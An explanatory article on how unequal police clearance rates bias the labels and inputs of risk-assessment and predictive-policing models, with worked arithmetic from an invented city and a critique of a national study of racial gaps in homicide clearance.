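# How unequal police clearance of cases biases predictive models trained on police records

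## What a cleared case is and how it becomes a training label

Police clear a case when they officially close it as solved, usually after arresting someone. Most recorded crimes are never cleared, and clearance rates differ between groups. In the United States, they vary with the victim's race, among other factors. Developers train predictive models on the same records. Courts and probation services use risk tools, which estimate a person's chance of a future outcome such as a new arrest, and some police forces use models to forecast where crime will occur or which investigations will succeed. An unsolved offence adds no arrest to anyone's record, so a model fitted to arrests reflects both who offends and whose cases the police solve. Unequal clearance can therefore raise or lower a group's scores, depending on the type of crime and what the model predicts.

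### From the offence to a row of data

Suppose a man released while awaiting trial for theft hits a stranger with a bottle outside a bar. Some years later, a team building a risk tool uses the court's files to make a table with one row for each released defendant. The first columns hold facts from the time of release, such as age and prior arrests. The last column holds a 1 if police arrested the person again within two years and a 0 if they did not. This column is the label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. The man has committed a new violent offence, but several people have to act before a 1 appears in his row.

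The police first have to learn of the assault. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes law enforcement as a funnel with all offending at the top and prison sentences at the bottom. Offences enter the funnel when a victim or third party reports them or when officers come across them, as often happens with drug possession and drink-driving. Officers who discover an offence on patrol usually have the offender in front of them, whereas a caller reporting an assault may not name a suspect.

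Many victims never report the crime to police. The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks US households about crimes whether or not police know of them, and *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives its latest results. Police learned of 69.1% of aggravated assaults in 2024, 40.4% of simple assaults and 23.6% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims who do not report may fear reprisal, want to keep the offender out of trouble, think the matter private or trivial, or expect that police could not or would not help. The estimates for individual offences are imprecise. The share of robberies reported to police rose from 42.4% to 73.4% in one year, and the 2024 estimates use only about half the usual sample because the other half answered a redesigned questionnaire.

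A report to the police does not guarantee a record. Police may decide that the incident was not a crime, or write it down and take it no further. If they find a suspect, an officer may make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or let the person go with an informal warning, which normally leaves nothing on file. After an arrest, more cases drop out at the charging decision and in court.

Developers must then link the arrest to the right person's row in the training data. The FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) records the victims, offenders and arrests for each incident. But Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that it has no identifiers for offenders. A researcher cannot tell from it whether two assaults had the same attacker, so NIBRS alone cannot supply a re-arrest label. Developers need records that identify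 the same person across arrests. Zilka and colleagues used court records from Harris County, Texas, which identify individuals but leave out anything that happened in other jurisdictions. If the man with the bottle moved away and police elsewhere arrested him, his label in such a file would still be 0.

### What counts as cleared

*The Puzzle of Clearance Rates, and What They Can Tell Us* (Leipold, 2021) describes the two ways US police clear a crime. In a clearance by arrest, they arrest a person, charge him and refer the case to the court. In an exceptional clearance, they close the case without an arrest. To do this, they must have identified and located the offender and gathered enough evidence to charge him. One of the listed reasons must also prevent the arrest: the offender has died, the victim refuses to cooperate, or another jurisdiction is prosecuting the offender for a different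 crime and has not extradited him.

The clearance rate is the number of crimes cleared divided by the number recorded. If police record forty aggravated assaults and clear twenty, the rate is 50%. The rate is based on the number of crimes, regardless of how many people are arrested, so arresting one burglar can clear five burglaries, while arresting three people for a single armed robbery clears one crime.

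Neither kind of clearance requires a conviction. Leipold uses "solved" and "cleared" interchangeably for convenience but warns that they differ, because police may have charged an innocent person. Detectives may also be fairly sure who committed a crime but leave the case open because the evidence would not support a charge or they cannot find the suspect. The assault outside the bar could therefore end in any of the following ways.

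| What happens after the assault | Is the case cleared? | Re-arrest label in the attacker's row |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the police | No case exists | 0 |
| Police record it and never identify the attacker | No | 0 |
| Police suspect the attacker but lack the evidence to charge him | No | 0 |
| Police have the evidence, but the victim will not cooperate and they make no arrest | Yes, exceptionally | 0 |
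| Police arrest and charge the attacker | Yes, by arrest | 1 |
| Police arrest and charge the wrong man | Yes, by arrest | 0, with a false 1 for the other man if he has a row |

The man did the same thing in every line, but his label is right in only one. Exceptional clearances raise the clearance rate without adding an arrest to anyone's record. Leipold complains that the figures police send to the FBI do not separate them from arrests. The incident-level NIBRS files make it possible to tell them apart, and Fogliato and colleagues dropped every exceptionally cleared incident before calculating arrest rates. A study that counts both kinds of clearance can get different results for the same police force than one that counts only arrests.

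### How often US police clear cases

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports a clearance rate of 47.4% for violent crime (murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) and 17.4% for property crime (burglary, larceny and vehicle theft). The violent-crime clearance rate was up from 44% in 2024, a figure given by the New York City Council. The two rates were similar in 2005, at 45.5% and 16.3%, and Leipold found them low and remarkably steady across four decades in which crime rose and then fell steeply.

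The 2025 totals also suggest that clearances and arrests correspond only loosely. Agencies reported 508,840 violent-crime clearances, while the FBI estimates that police made 413,991 arrests for violent crime. Exceptional clearances would push clearances above arrests, and so would single arrests that cleared several offences. The published totals do not show how much each contributes.

Murder has the highest clearance rate of the major offences and, lately, the least stable. *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (Asher, 2026) uses the FBI's monthly counts to calculate that police cleared 66.5% of murders in 2025, compared with roughly 50% in 2021 and 2022. Clearance rates based on the monthly counts have recently come within about half a percentage point of the official annual figure. After the full annual data appeared, Asher (2026) described the clearance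 rates for murder, robbery and burglary as the highest in decades.

Asher attributes part of the rise in murder clearances to police having fewer murders to investigate, and part to a smaller share of those murders being shootings, which are harder to solve. He does not trust the very high rates of the 1960s and 1970s. He follows the economist Philip Cook in attributing much of the later fall to police demanding better evidence before making an arrest. A high clearance rate can therefore come from good detective work or from a low threshold for arrest, and a low threshold puts more false 1s into the data.

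Police clear a much smaller share of robberies, and the rate varies between cities. *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages* (2026) gives a national robbery clearance rate of 27.6%, evidently for a year before 2025, and a Baltimore rate of 44% in 2025, up from 35% in 2024. If those extra clearances were mostly arrests, a Baltimore robber was more likely to be arrested in 2025 than one who did the same thing a year earlier. Developers who pool data from several years or cities therefore combine labels made under different conditions.

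Reporting and clearance figures together give a rough estimate of how much offending is missing from arrest data. In 2024, police learned of 60.2% of the rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults counted in the NCVS. If they cleared 44% of those, about 26 in every 100 such offences ended in a clearance. The share that ended in an arrest must be lower, because some clearances were exceptional and some reports never became records. The two sources do not match exactly, since the survey cannot cover murder and counts victims, while the FBI mostly counts offences.

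### Proxy labels, label bias and calibration

Judges deciding whether to release someone want to know whether that person will commit new crimes, but police records contain only new arrests. Re-arrest is therefore a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. If police missed the same share of offenders in every group, the model would underestimate everyone's risk, but comparisons between groups would suffer much less. Label bias arises when the error differs systematically between groups. The error depends on the labelling probability, which is the chance that an offence is recorded against the person who committed it and combines every step from the victim's phone call to the arrest.

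Police practice can move this probability in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which officers go looking for. More arrests per offence lead to higher scores, but where police clear fewer of the crimes a group commits, its members have fewer arrests per offence and their scores may be too low. To avoid the bias in drug and traffic arrests, recent validation studies have preferred re-arrest for violent crime as a label, on the grounds that police have less discretion over whether to arrest for violence. This label removes one source of bias but leaves the model more exposed to unequal clearance.

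Reports of unequal clearance often group cases by victim, but a training label is attached to the offender. If police solve fewer attacks on the residents of one neighbourhood, the missing arrests are those of the attackers, who may live there or elsewhere. Identifying whose risk scores are affected therefore requires knowing who offends against whom.

Developers usually defend a risk tool by showing that it is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among people given a 30% chance, for example, about 30 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. Developers can check this against re-arrests, which are recorded, but not directly against reoffending.

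The best-known dispute over a risk tool shows how easily people overlook this distinction. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants with no later recorded reoffence, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones, which means it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Critics answered that COMPAS was calibrated and that unequal error rates did not by themselves prove racial bias. Later work showed that when groups have different recidivism rates, no tool can balance the error rates and also make a high-risk rating equally reliable for each group. Fogliato and colleagues object that much of the research that followed treated the recorded outcome as the true one. Two people equally likely to reoffend may not be equally likely to have an arrest recorded, so a tool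 could pass any of these tests on re-arrest and fail the same test on reoffending. The section "How unequal clearance changes a risk score" gives the arithmetic for the size of the resulting error.

### Three kinds of model

Clearance most directly affects models that predict a person's future conduct. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, includes one score for any new arrest and another for a new violent arrest. The British Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) predicts reconviction. Most tools of this type also use prior arrests or convictions as inputs, so clearance affects both the inputs and the label. If a man's earlier assaults went unsolved, his record is shorter, and if his next assault also goes unsolved, the data show him as not having reoffended. Reconviction is a stricter label than rearrest because a court has to find the person guilty. This excludes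 some wrongful arrests, but it also excludes real offences whose prosecutions collapse, and it still misses cases that police never cleared. Many pretrial tools also predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. That label hardly depends on detective work, because the court observes the absence itself.

Models that forecast where crime will happen typically use recorded incidents at a given place and time as their labels. An unsolved burglary therefore counts as much as a solved one, because the label doesn't require an identified offender. The main weakness of these models is that their data depend on which crimes people report and which ones patrols find. Clearance affects the labels directly only if developers use arrests instead of incident reports. It may also affect them more slowly by changing what people report. Some victims don't report crimes because they expect nothing from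 the police, and those in neighbourhoods where cases are seldom solved have reason to expect that. Recorded crime there could then fall even if actual crime does not.

In a model that predicts whether police will solve a case, clearance is the label, and each row is a case instead of a person. Zilka and colleagues mention tools that help police decide which crimes to investigate, and such a prediction is an obvious basis for that decision. A police force would want to know a case's solvability, which is how easily someone could solve it given the evidence and circumstances, regardless of how hard anyone tries. The clearance record does not separate solvability from effort. An uncleared burglary is labeled 0 whether it had no witnesses or fingerprints or had a good witness whom no detective went to see.

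## How unequal clearance changes a risk score

The size and direction of the error in a group's scores depend on whom its members harm, how often victims report the offences and how many of the group's arrests are for drugs.

### The labelling formula

A released defendant can get a 1 in the label column in two ways. He can reoffend and be caught, or he can stay out of trouble and police can arrest him anyway. Adding the two chances gives:

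P(re-arrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest if he reoffends) + P(no reoffence) × P(arrest if he does not)

If police never arrest the wrong person, the second product is zero. The chance of arrest after a real offence is the labelling probability, which leaves:

P(re-arrest) = P(reoffence) × labelling probability

*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) derives the same product for medicine, where doctors diagnose only some of the patients who have a condition. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves it for any data that omits some genuine cases but records no false ones.

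A group's labelling probability is an average over its true cases. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for such data, gives each true case its own chance of getting a label and averages those chances. In crime data the true cases are offences, so the average covers only the victims a group actually harms. For an offence with a victim, the chance of a label is the product of three probabilities: that someone reports the offence, that police record the report, and that they clear it by arresting the offender. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) builds the same chain into its model, under the assumption that an offence unknown to the police cannot lead to an arrest.

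### Two groups that reoffend equally

In an invented city with two groups, A and B, 30% of released defendants in each group commit one new violent offence within two years. Victims report every offence and police record every report, so only clearance differs. Police arrest the offender in 60% of cases with a victim from A and in 40% of cases with a victim from B. In both groups, 80% of offences are against a member of the offender's own group and 20% are against a member of the other group.

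A's labelling probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. B's is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. Multiplying each by 30% gives re-arrest rates of 16.8% for A and 13.2% for B. A model calibrated to re-arrest in both groups will score A 27% higher on average, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. If group membership were the model's only input, a court that detained everyone scoring above 15% would detain all of A and release all of B.

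The 12-point gap between the labelling probabilities is the 60-point difference in the share of each group's victims who belong to A, multiplied by the 20-point difference in clearance rates between offences against A and offences against B. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. For example, if both groups took half their victims from A and half from B, both labelling probabilities would be 50%, even though police would still solve far fewer offences against members of B.

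In this city the police clear a smaller share of cases with victims from B, so B's defendants get lower scores, which may not help B as a whole. If courts release more of B's defendants because of the low scores, members of B will be the victims in 80% of any violence that follows. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that detention rules that are too lenient toward Black defendants harm the defendants' own community when violence mostly stays within it.

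Differences in reporting can completely offset a clearance gap. Suppose members of A report 40% of the offences against them and members of B report 60%. Offences against A then lead to an arrest 0.4 × 60% = 24% of the time, and offences against B 0.6 × 40% = 24% of the time. Both groups of offenders are equally likely to be labelled, so their scores are equal again. Something like this may happen in the United States. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes with Black victims generally reach the police more often than other crimes, even if Black victims may cooperate less with an investigation. Because clearance rates cover only recorded cases, a gap between them does not by itself show how far the labels differ.

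The re-arrest data don't reveal the problem either. Rates of 16.8% and 13.2% would also appear if police caught exactly half of the reoffenders in each group and the groups reoffended at 33.6% and 26.4%. In that case the difference in scores would be correct. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) names differential involvement in crime and differential law enforcement as two possible causes of racial gaps in re-arrest. Anyone who knew the true probability that a reoffender in each group is caught could divide the re-arrest rates by it, as the section "Methods for correcting the bias" explains, but that probability can't be worked out from re-arrest data alone.

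### How drug arrests reverse the order

Many tools predict any new arrest, including arrests for drug offences, which police find mostly through patrols and searches. Suppose that in each group another 50% of defendants commit drug offences but no violence. Police arrest 2% of these people in A and 10% in B, where they patrol more heavily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a violent offence | 30% | 30% |
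| Chance of arrest for it | 56% | 44% |
| Re-arrested for violence | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Commit only drug offences | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of arrest for them | 2% | 10% |
| Re-arrested for drugs | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Re-arrested for anything | 17.8% | 18.2% |

B now has the higher re-arrest rate, although the two groups behave identically and police still clear fewer of B's violent offences. If A's chance of a drug arrest is 2%, B's re-arrest rate exceeds A's once B's chance of a drug arrest passes 9.2%. The Public Safety Assessment provides separate scores for violent re-arrest and any re-arrest, so a court using both could find B safer than A on the first and slightly riskier on the second.

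The drug figures match the higher risk of drug arrest that racial minorities face in the United States. For violence, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites work in which the racial mix of arrestees matches that of the offenders victims describe, and another study in which White offenders were somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. The measured rates are in "Arrest rates by the race of victim and offender". If both patterns hold in the same place, the direction of a tool's bias depends on how much of its label consists of drug arrests.

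The direction of the bias can also depend on how developers handle cases where nobody observed the outcome. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) study police searches for contraband, where the outcome is known only for people officers searched. They prove that if a model learns only from searches, greater police bias against a group makes the model more favourable to that group, which they call bias reversal. Biased officers search the group less selectively and find contraband in a smaller share of searches, so the group looks less risky.

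Suppose that 10 people carry contraband in each of two groups of 100. Police search the 20 most suspicious people in one group and find contraband on 6, but search all 100 in the other and find it on 10. A model trained only on the searches puts the risk at 30% for the lightly searched group and 10% for the heavily searched one. If the developers instead record a 0 for everyone police did not search, the figures become 6% and 10%, and the heavily searched group looks riskier. Rambachan and Roth confirm that filling in zeros can bring back the familiar pattern, in which the model inherits the officers' bias. Re-arrest tables are filled with zeros in this way, so groups that police pursue less get lower scores.

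### What false arrests would change

The formula above assumed that police never arrest the wrong person. Without that assumption, the second product must be included again. In the invented city (before the drug offences), it applies to the 70% of each group who do not reoffend. If police wrongly arrested 1% of these people in A and 3% in B, the re-arrest rates would be 17.5% and 15.3%. The gap would close completely if the wrongful arrest rate were about 5 percentage points higher in B. Nobody can rule out such an effect from national data, because NIBRS has no field that identifies wrongful arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that these may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for the most serious offences.

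Some developers train on convictions for this reason. The model in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, for example, uses a national database of convicted offenders. This stricter label does not change the clearance gap. If courts convict in 70% of arrests for both groups, the labelling probabilities fall from 56% and 44% to 39.2% and 30.8%, and A's score is still 27% higher than B's.

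### Why leaving out race does not remove the gap

Most developers leave race out of their models. If the model had no other input related to group, and the groups were the same size, everyone in the invented city would score 15%, the average of the two re-arrest rates. That is half the true risk for both groups, so the error is the same for each.

Real models have inputs other than group membership. Suppose the city has a northern and a southern district, with 90% of A living in the north and 90% of B in the south, and the model uses the district where a defendant lives. The re-arrest rate is 16.4% in the north and 13.6% in the south. The model assigns these rates as scores, so the average score is 16.2% for A and 13.8% for B. This gap of 2.3 points is 64% of the 3.6-point gap that appeared when the model used group membership directly. Any input that helps to predict whom a person is likely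 to harm can also preserve part of the gap, and several weak predictors together may preserve as much as one strong one.

Differences in clearance between cities bias a risk score in the same way. Police made an arrest in about half of simple assaults in Nashville and about a quarter in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues expect a tool trained on re-arrests from both cities to underestimate the risk of the kinds of defendant more common in Memphis. They expect a similar error for sex offenders, because arrests for rape are rare.

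*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that removing inputs cannot solve the problem because the disparity lies in the event the tool predicts. If police arrested one group more often in the past, an accurate model will predict more arrests for that group, and removing inputs reduces the disparity only by making the predictions worse. Mayson also rejects adjusting the scores to fit offending rates that nobody knows. In her view, if no data fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and it is not acceptable to predict "any arrest" instead because that is easier to measure.

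Her point about accuracy holds for predictions of arrest, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that it can fail for predictions of offending. Suppose two men of the same age have three prior arrests each, and one lives where police catch most offenders while the other lives where they catch few. The second man has probably committed more offences, since it takes more of them to be arrested three times there. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he is also more likely to offend again. A model that includes neighbourhood will still give him the lower score, because he is less likely to be arrested. It predicts arrests better than a model without neighbourhood, but it predicts offending worse.

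From this they derive a rule for when to leave an input out. The rule depends on how the input correlates with the label and with the true outcome when the other inputs are held fixed. If the two correlations have opposite signs, or if the correlation with the true outcome is zero, a model trained on the label will predict the true outcome better without that input. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the input. In the invented city, district is unrelated to reoffending, so the rule is to drop it, which returns everyone's score to 15%.

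Applying the rule to a real tool is harder because developers can calculate only the correlation with the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one large US county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on re-arrests but had to simulate reoffending, using age, prior arrests and an assumed effect of having been arrested in a heavily policed district. They then trained two models on the re-arrests, one with the district and one without. The model without the district was better at ranking simulated reoffenders above everyone else when the assumed effect was negative, but the model with it was better when the effect was sufficiently positive. Developers can't determine from police records which assumption is right.

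Dropping inputs can also cause problems. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring their individual finances. The scores are calibrated, because Black and White applicants with the same score default equally often, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in low-scoring postcodes. A developer who removes an informative input to reduce label bias may similarly give the same score to people whose risks differ.

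### When the inputs are biased too

Unequal clearance also distorts prior arrest counts, which most risk tools use. Zilka and colleagues estimate how many offences lie behind a group's record by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate. In the invented city, one prior arrest represents, on average, 1.8 offences in A (1 / 0.56) and 2.3 in B (1 / 0.44). One person's record may be far from these averages.

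*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* distinguishes errors in the label from errors in the inputs, which it calls feature bias. Input errors are much easier to fix if the label is accurate. Developers can include group membership as an input or fit a separate model for each group, so that the same record is weighted differently depending on the group. In the paper's example, a Black and a White defendant have made the same number of drug sales, but the Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests. A model with an accurate label and race among its inputs could learn to give each of those arrests less weight.

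This remedy does not work when unequal clearance also affects the label. Suppose a man from A and a man from B have each committed 25 past offences, and each past offence adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of another, so both have a 30% chance of reoffending. If their records match their groups' averages, the man from A has 14 prior arrests and the man from B has 11.

If developers could train the model on actual reoffending and include group membership, it would learn to add 2.14 points for each prior arrest in A (30 / 14) and 2.73 in B (30 / 11), and both men would correctly score 30%. With re-arrest as the label, the men's chances of re-arrest are 16.8% in A and 13.2% in B, so the model learns to add 1.2 points per prior arrest in both groups (16.8 / 14 and 13.2 / 11). Including group membership changes nothing, because a prior arrest predicts re-arrest equally well in both groups,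 and the man from A still scores 27% higher.

A common check on a risk tool is whether its inputs are equally predictive for every group. This tool would pass both that check and a test of calibration against re-arrest, without using race. The biases in past and future arrests cancel exactly only if police clear cases at the same rates before and after the defendant's release and chance plays no part in anyone's record. Even so, an equal relationship between past and future arrests is weak evidence that either measures offending equally across groups.

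### Frequent offenders

So far each reoffender in the city has committed one new offence. People who commit several have more chances to be caught, and one arrest is enough to make a yes-or-no label positive. If each offence has the same labelling probability c and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one arrest after k offences is 1 − (1 − c)^k.

A person who commits one offence has a 56% chance of a positive label in A and a 44% chance in B. For someone who commits five, the chances are 98.4% and 94.5%. The chance is 27% higher in A than in B after one offence, but only 4% higher after five. Label bias therefore shrinks as the number of offences rises, at least if frequent offenders are as easy to catch as anyone else.

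Frequent offenders may be less likely to be arrested for each crime they commit. Fogliato and colleagues cite research that generally found this, including a small group who committed more than 100 crimes a year with a low chance of arrest for each. If the chances of arrest per offence were half as high for people who commit five offences, at 28% and 22%, their chances of at least one arrest would be 80.7% and 71.1%, with A's 13% higher.

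The gap does not shrink in the same way for inputs that count arrests. Five offences lead to an average of 2.8 arrests in A and 2.2 in B, so the count is still 27% higher in A. A tool that uses the number of prior arrests will therefore understate the histories of B's frequent offenders, even where its label identifies nearly all of them.

How often people offend also affects who appears in the training data, since a person usually has to be arrested to be included. Suppose half of the offenders in each group commit one offence and half commit five. With the original labelling probabilities, frequent offenders make up 64% of those arrested in A and 68% of those arrested in B, because low clearance filters out more of B's occasional offenders. B's arrested members are therefore somewhat more likely to reoffend than A's, even though the two groups as a whole behave identically. A correct tool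 would give B's arrested members higher scores. Criminologists use the term "stochastic selectivity" for the way frequent offenders are overrepresented among people caught.

### How little of the bias anyone has measured

All these calculations use invented probabilities. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime and describe several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a risk tool. Such records can distort the label and the inputs, change which offenders enter the training data, and mislead the people who check the finished tool. Neil and Zanger-Tishler conclude that most tests for algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and that little research has tried to measure how much bias the arrest records create.

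When Zilka and colleagues compared people with similar arrest histories, the racial bias in risk tools looked fairly modest. They caution that their comparison can mislead, because people with the same number of arrests may have committed very different numbers of crimes. In the invented city, it would match a man from A who had committed about 20 offences with a man from B who had committed 25, because both had 11 prior arrests.

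A few newer papers offer numbers or methods. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses data from COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, and reports that a standard AI model amplified racial bias by 10.66 percentage points, an increase of 20.58%. The paper attributes this to using re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. But COMPAS data contain no unsolved offences, so the figure cannot show how much of the bias comes from unequal clearance. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* introduces a method for assessing forecasts of where crime will occur in Chicago. The method compares predicted with actual crime in each neighbourhood and identifies which ethnic groups live where crime is over-predicted or under-predicted. Because it measures errors by neighbourhood, it does not show errors in the scores of individual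 defendants.

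## National records of which homicides are solved

Clearance gaps are easiest to measure for homicide. Police learn of almost every killing, so differences in reporting, which can offset a clearance gap for assault, hardly matter. The FBI also has files on individual victims going back to 1976, which show that US police solve a smaller share of killings when the victim is Black. Criminologists have argued since the 1970s over how much of this difference comes from the victim's race and how much from the circumstances of the killing.

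### Two accounts of why killings go unsolved

The sociologist Donald Black proposed in 1976 that law is a quantity, and that people get more or less of it depending on their social position. Campedelli (2024), in *Homicides involving Black victims are less likely to be cleared*, lists the five dimensions of Black's theory: wealth and rank, closeness to the productive life of the community, culture, organisation, and how much social control a person has already been under. Applied to murder, the theory predicts that police work less hard when the victim was poor, unemployed, young, female, from a racial minority or already known to the courts. Rizzotti notes that many minority residents of large US cities also believe police investigate less thoroughly when the victim is not White.

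Marvin Wolfgang in 1958, and Michael Gottfredson and Michael Hindelang in 1979, argued that murder is too serious for police to put less effort into some cases than others. In their view, whether police solve a murder depends on the circumstances of the killing and the evidence it leaves. A stabbing brings the killer into contact with the victim and leaves more evidence than a shooting. A killing indoors preserves evidence better and is more often committed by someone the victim knew. Killings during another felony are harder to solve. Kenneth Litwin later added that police forces have a reason to pursue every case because they want good clearance rates. Campedelli cites a finding that Black Americans die in gun homicides at 12 times the rate of White Americans. Since shootings leave less evidence, this account predicts a racial gap in clearance even if detectives treat every case alike.

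A third explanation is that witnesses in some places are less willing to help the police. Fagan and Geller (2018), in *Police, Race, and the Production of Capital Homicides*, argue that aggressive policing discourages residents from helping with investigations. They cite research from Milwaukee, where 911 calls fell sharply after an incident of police violence against an unarmed Black man, and from Cleveland, where having a witness improved the chance of clearance only in the more socially organised communities. Fear can also keep witnesses silent. In St. Louis, relatives of some victims told The Marshall Project (2024) that people who claimed to know about the killings would not talk to the police. In 2017, someone shot and killed a potential witness there as he waited for his school bus. Detectives in such places could solve fewer cases even if they worked as hard as detectives elsewhere.

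Small studies disagree on whether clearance differs by race. Campedelli lists seven that found a racial gap and three that found no effect of race, and two studies of Chicago, both published in 2007, reached opposite results. Most of the studies covered a single city or a few years.

### Two national files and what they count as solved

Campedelli used two files covering 1991 to 2020. The first comes from the Murder Accountability Project (MAP), a nonprofit that starts with the homicide reports police send to the FBI and uses freedom-of-information requests to add killings that police never reported. MAP had collected more than 21,000 of these when The Marshall Project published *Why Are American Cops So Bad at Catching Killers* in 2015. Its file for Campedelli's period lists 522,278 victims, including 32,993 added through such requests.

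MAP has no official record of whether police solved each case, so researchers infer it. They count a case as solved if the report gives the offender's sex and as unsolved if the sex is unknown. This inflates the clearance rate, because a report may give the sex of someone police never identified, such as a man a witness saw running away. The rule counts 67% of killings in 2020 as solved, whereas Asher's calculation from FBI counts gives roughly 50% for 2021.

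The second file, from NIBRS, has 98,677 victims. It counts a case as solved if police arrested at least one person or cleared it exceptionally. These outcomes are official, but the coverage is poor. The file has no homicides from California, Florida, New Jersey or Alaska and 22 from New York, while about a third of the victims come from Michigan, South Carolina and Tennessee. Campedelli also included negligent manslaughter and justifiable homicide, which are different from murder.

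He compared Black victims with all other victims because neither file records Hispanic ethnicity reliably. About 93% of the non-Black victims in each file are White.

| | MAP | NIBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, Black victims | 62.3% | 52.3% |
| Solved, non-Black victims | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| Raw gap | 13.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Adjusted gap, matched victims | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Adjusted gap, all victims | 4.8 points | 4.1 points |
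| Same, adding the victim's relationship to the offender: matched victims | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Same, adding the relationship: all victims | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

### How the adjusted gap is calculated

Exact matching first sorts the victims into cells. Victims in the same cell share eight characteristics: sex, five-year age band, number of victims, number of offenders, decade, state, type of police agency, and whether the agency had another homicide in the same month. One cell might contain men aged 25 to 29 who were killed in Illinois in the 2000s, in cases with one victim and one offender, where the local police had another homicide that month.

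Campedelli dropped cells that contained only Black or only non-Black victims, since they allow no comparison. This left 87% of the MAP victims and 72% of the NIBRS victims. Campedelli then weighted the remaining non-Black victims to match the distribution of Black victims across the cells. In a cell with 30 Black victims and 10 others, for example, each of the 10 would count three times.

The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that police solve a case from its characteristics. Campedelli included race, the matched characteristics, the weapon and the circumstances, such as a robbery or a domestic quarrel. For NIBRS he added the type of location and the kind of town or city. The model predicts each victim's chance of clearance twice, once as a Black victim and once as a non-Black one, with everything else unchanged. The adjusted gap in the table is the average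 difference between the two predictions, called the average marginal effect. He also ran the regression on all victims without matching, to check whether dropping so many had distorted the result.

The paper gives these effects as percentages, but they are percentage points. Among 50,000 Black victims, a gap of 3.4 to 4.8 points amounts to 1,700 to 2,400 more unsolved killings than if the victims had not been Black. Extending the MAP data back to 1976 reduces the gap to between 2 and 3 points. The NIBRS cases that police solved took about two days longer when the victim was Black.

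The raw gap is much larger because it also includes differences in how and where people die. Suppose that police solve 80% of stabbings and 50% of shootings, whoever the victim is. If 80% of Black victims and 50% of other victims die in shootings, and the rest in stabbings, police will solve 56% of Black victims' cases and 65% of other victims' cases. Adjusting for the weapon reduces this 9-point raw gap to zero.

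In the real data, dropping the unmatched victims by itself narrowed the gap for men only from 12 points to 10 in MAP and left it at 12 in NIBRS. Most of the reduction therefore came from the weights and the regression, and it depends on which characteristics Campedelli chose to include.

### Why the results by sex and decade say little

Campedelli reports that the race effect is slightly larger for men than for women (4.5 points against 3.9 in the matched MAP data, and 3.4 against 3.3 in NIBRS). He also reports that the effect grew slightly over time, from 4.3 points in the 1990s to 4.6 in the 2010s in MAP and from 3.0 to 3.4 in NIBRS.

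The design of the model largely determines these results. Its published equation has one coefficient for race and no term that lets the effect of race differ by sex or decade. In a logistic regression, the same coefficient changes a probability less the further that probability is from 50%. Police solve a larger share of killings of women than of men, so the shared coefficient produces a smaller effect for women whether or not race matters less in their cases.

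The raw figures vary far more. In MAP, the gap in clearance rates between Black and non-Black victims grew from 8 percentage points in the 1990s to 12 in the 2000s and 20 in the 2010s. In NIBRS, it was 12 points for men and 4 for women. A model with a separate race coefficient for each decade could show whether the gap in MAP widened because the killings changed or for some other reason.

### Controls that depend on the investigation

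FBK, Campedelli's research institute, announced the study in *Measuring inequalities with statistical models* (2024) as an answer that is "not merely correlational". The paper uses causal language for the gap but states that its data cannot explain why it exists.

Campedelli writes that a causal estimate must control for everything that influences both the victim's race and the chance of clearance, and must leave out anything that race may have affected. He kept the weapon and the circumstances out of the matching because race may have affected them, but then put them in the regression. A person's race is settled long before anyone chooses a weapon or a place to attack, so race can affect clearance through these characteristics. Holding them fixed removes that part of the effect, and the adjusted gap therefore cannot be the whole effect of a victim's race.

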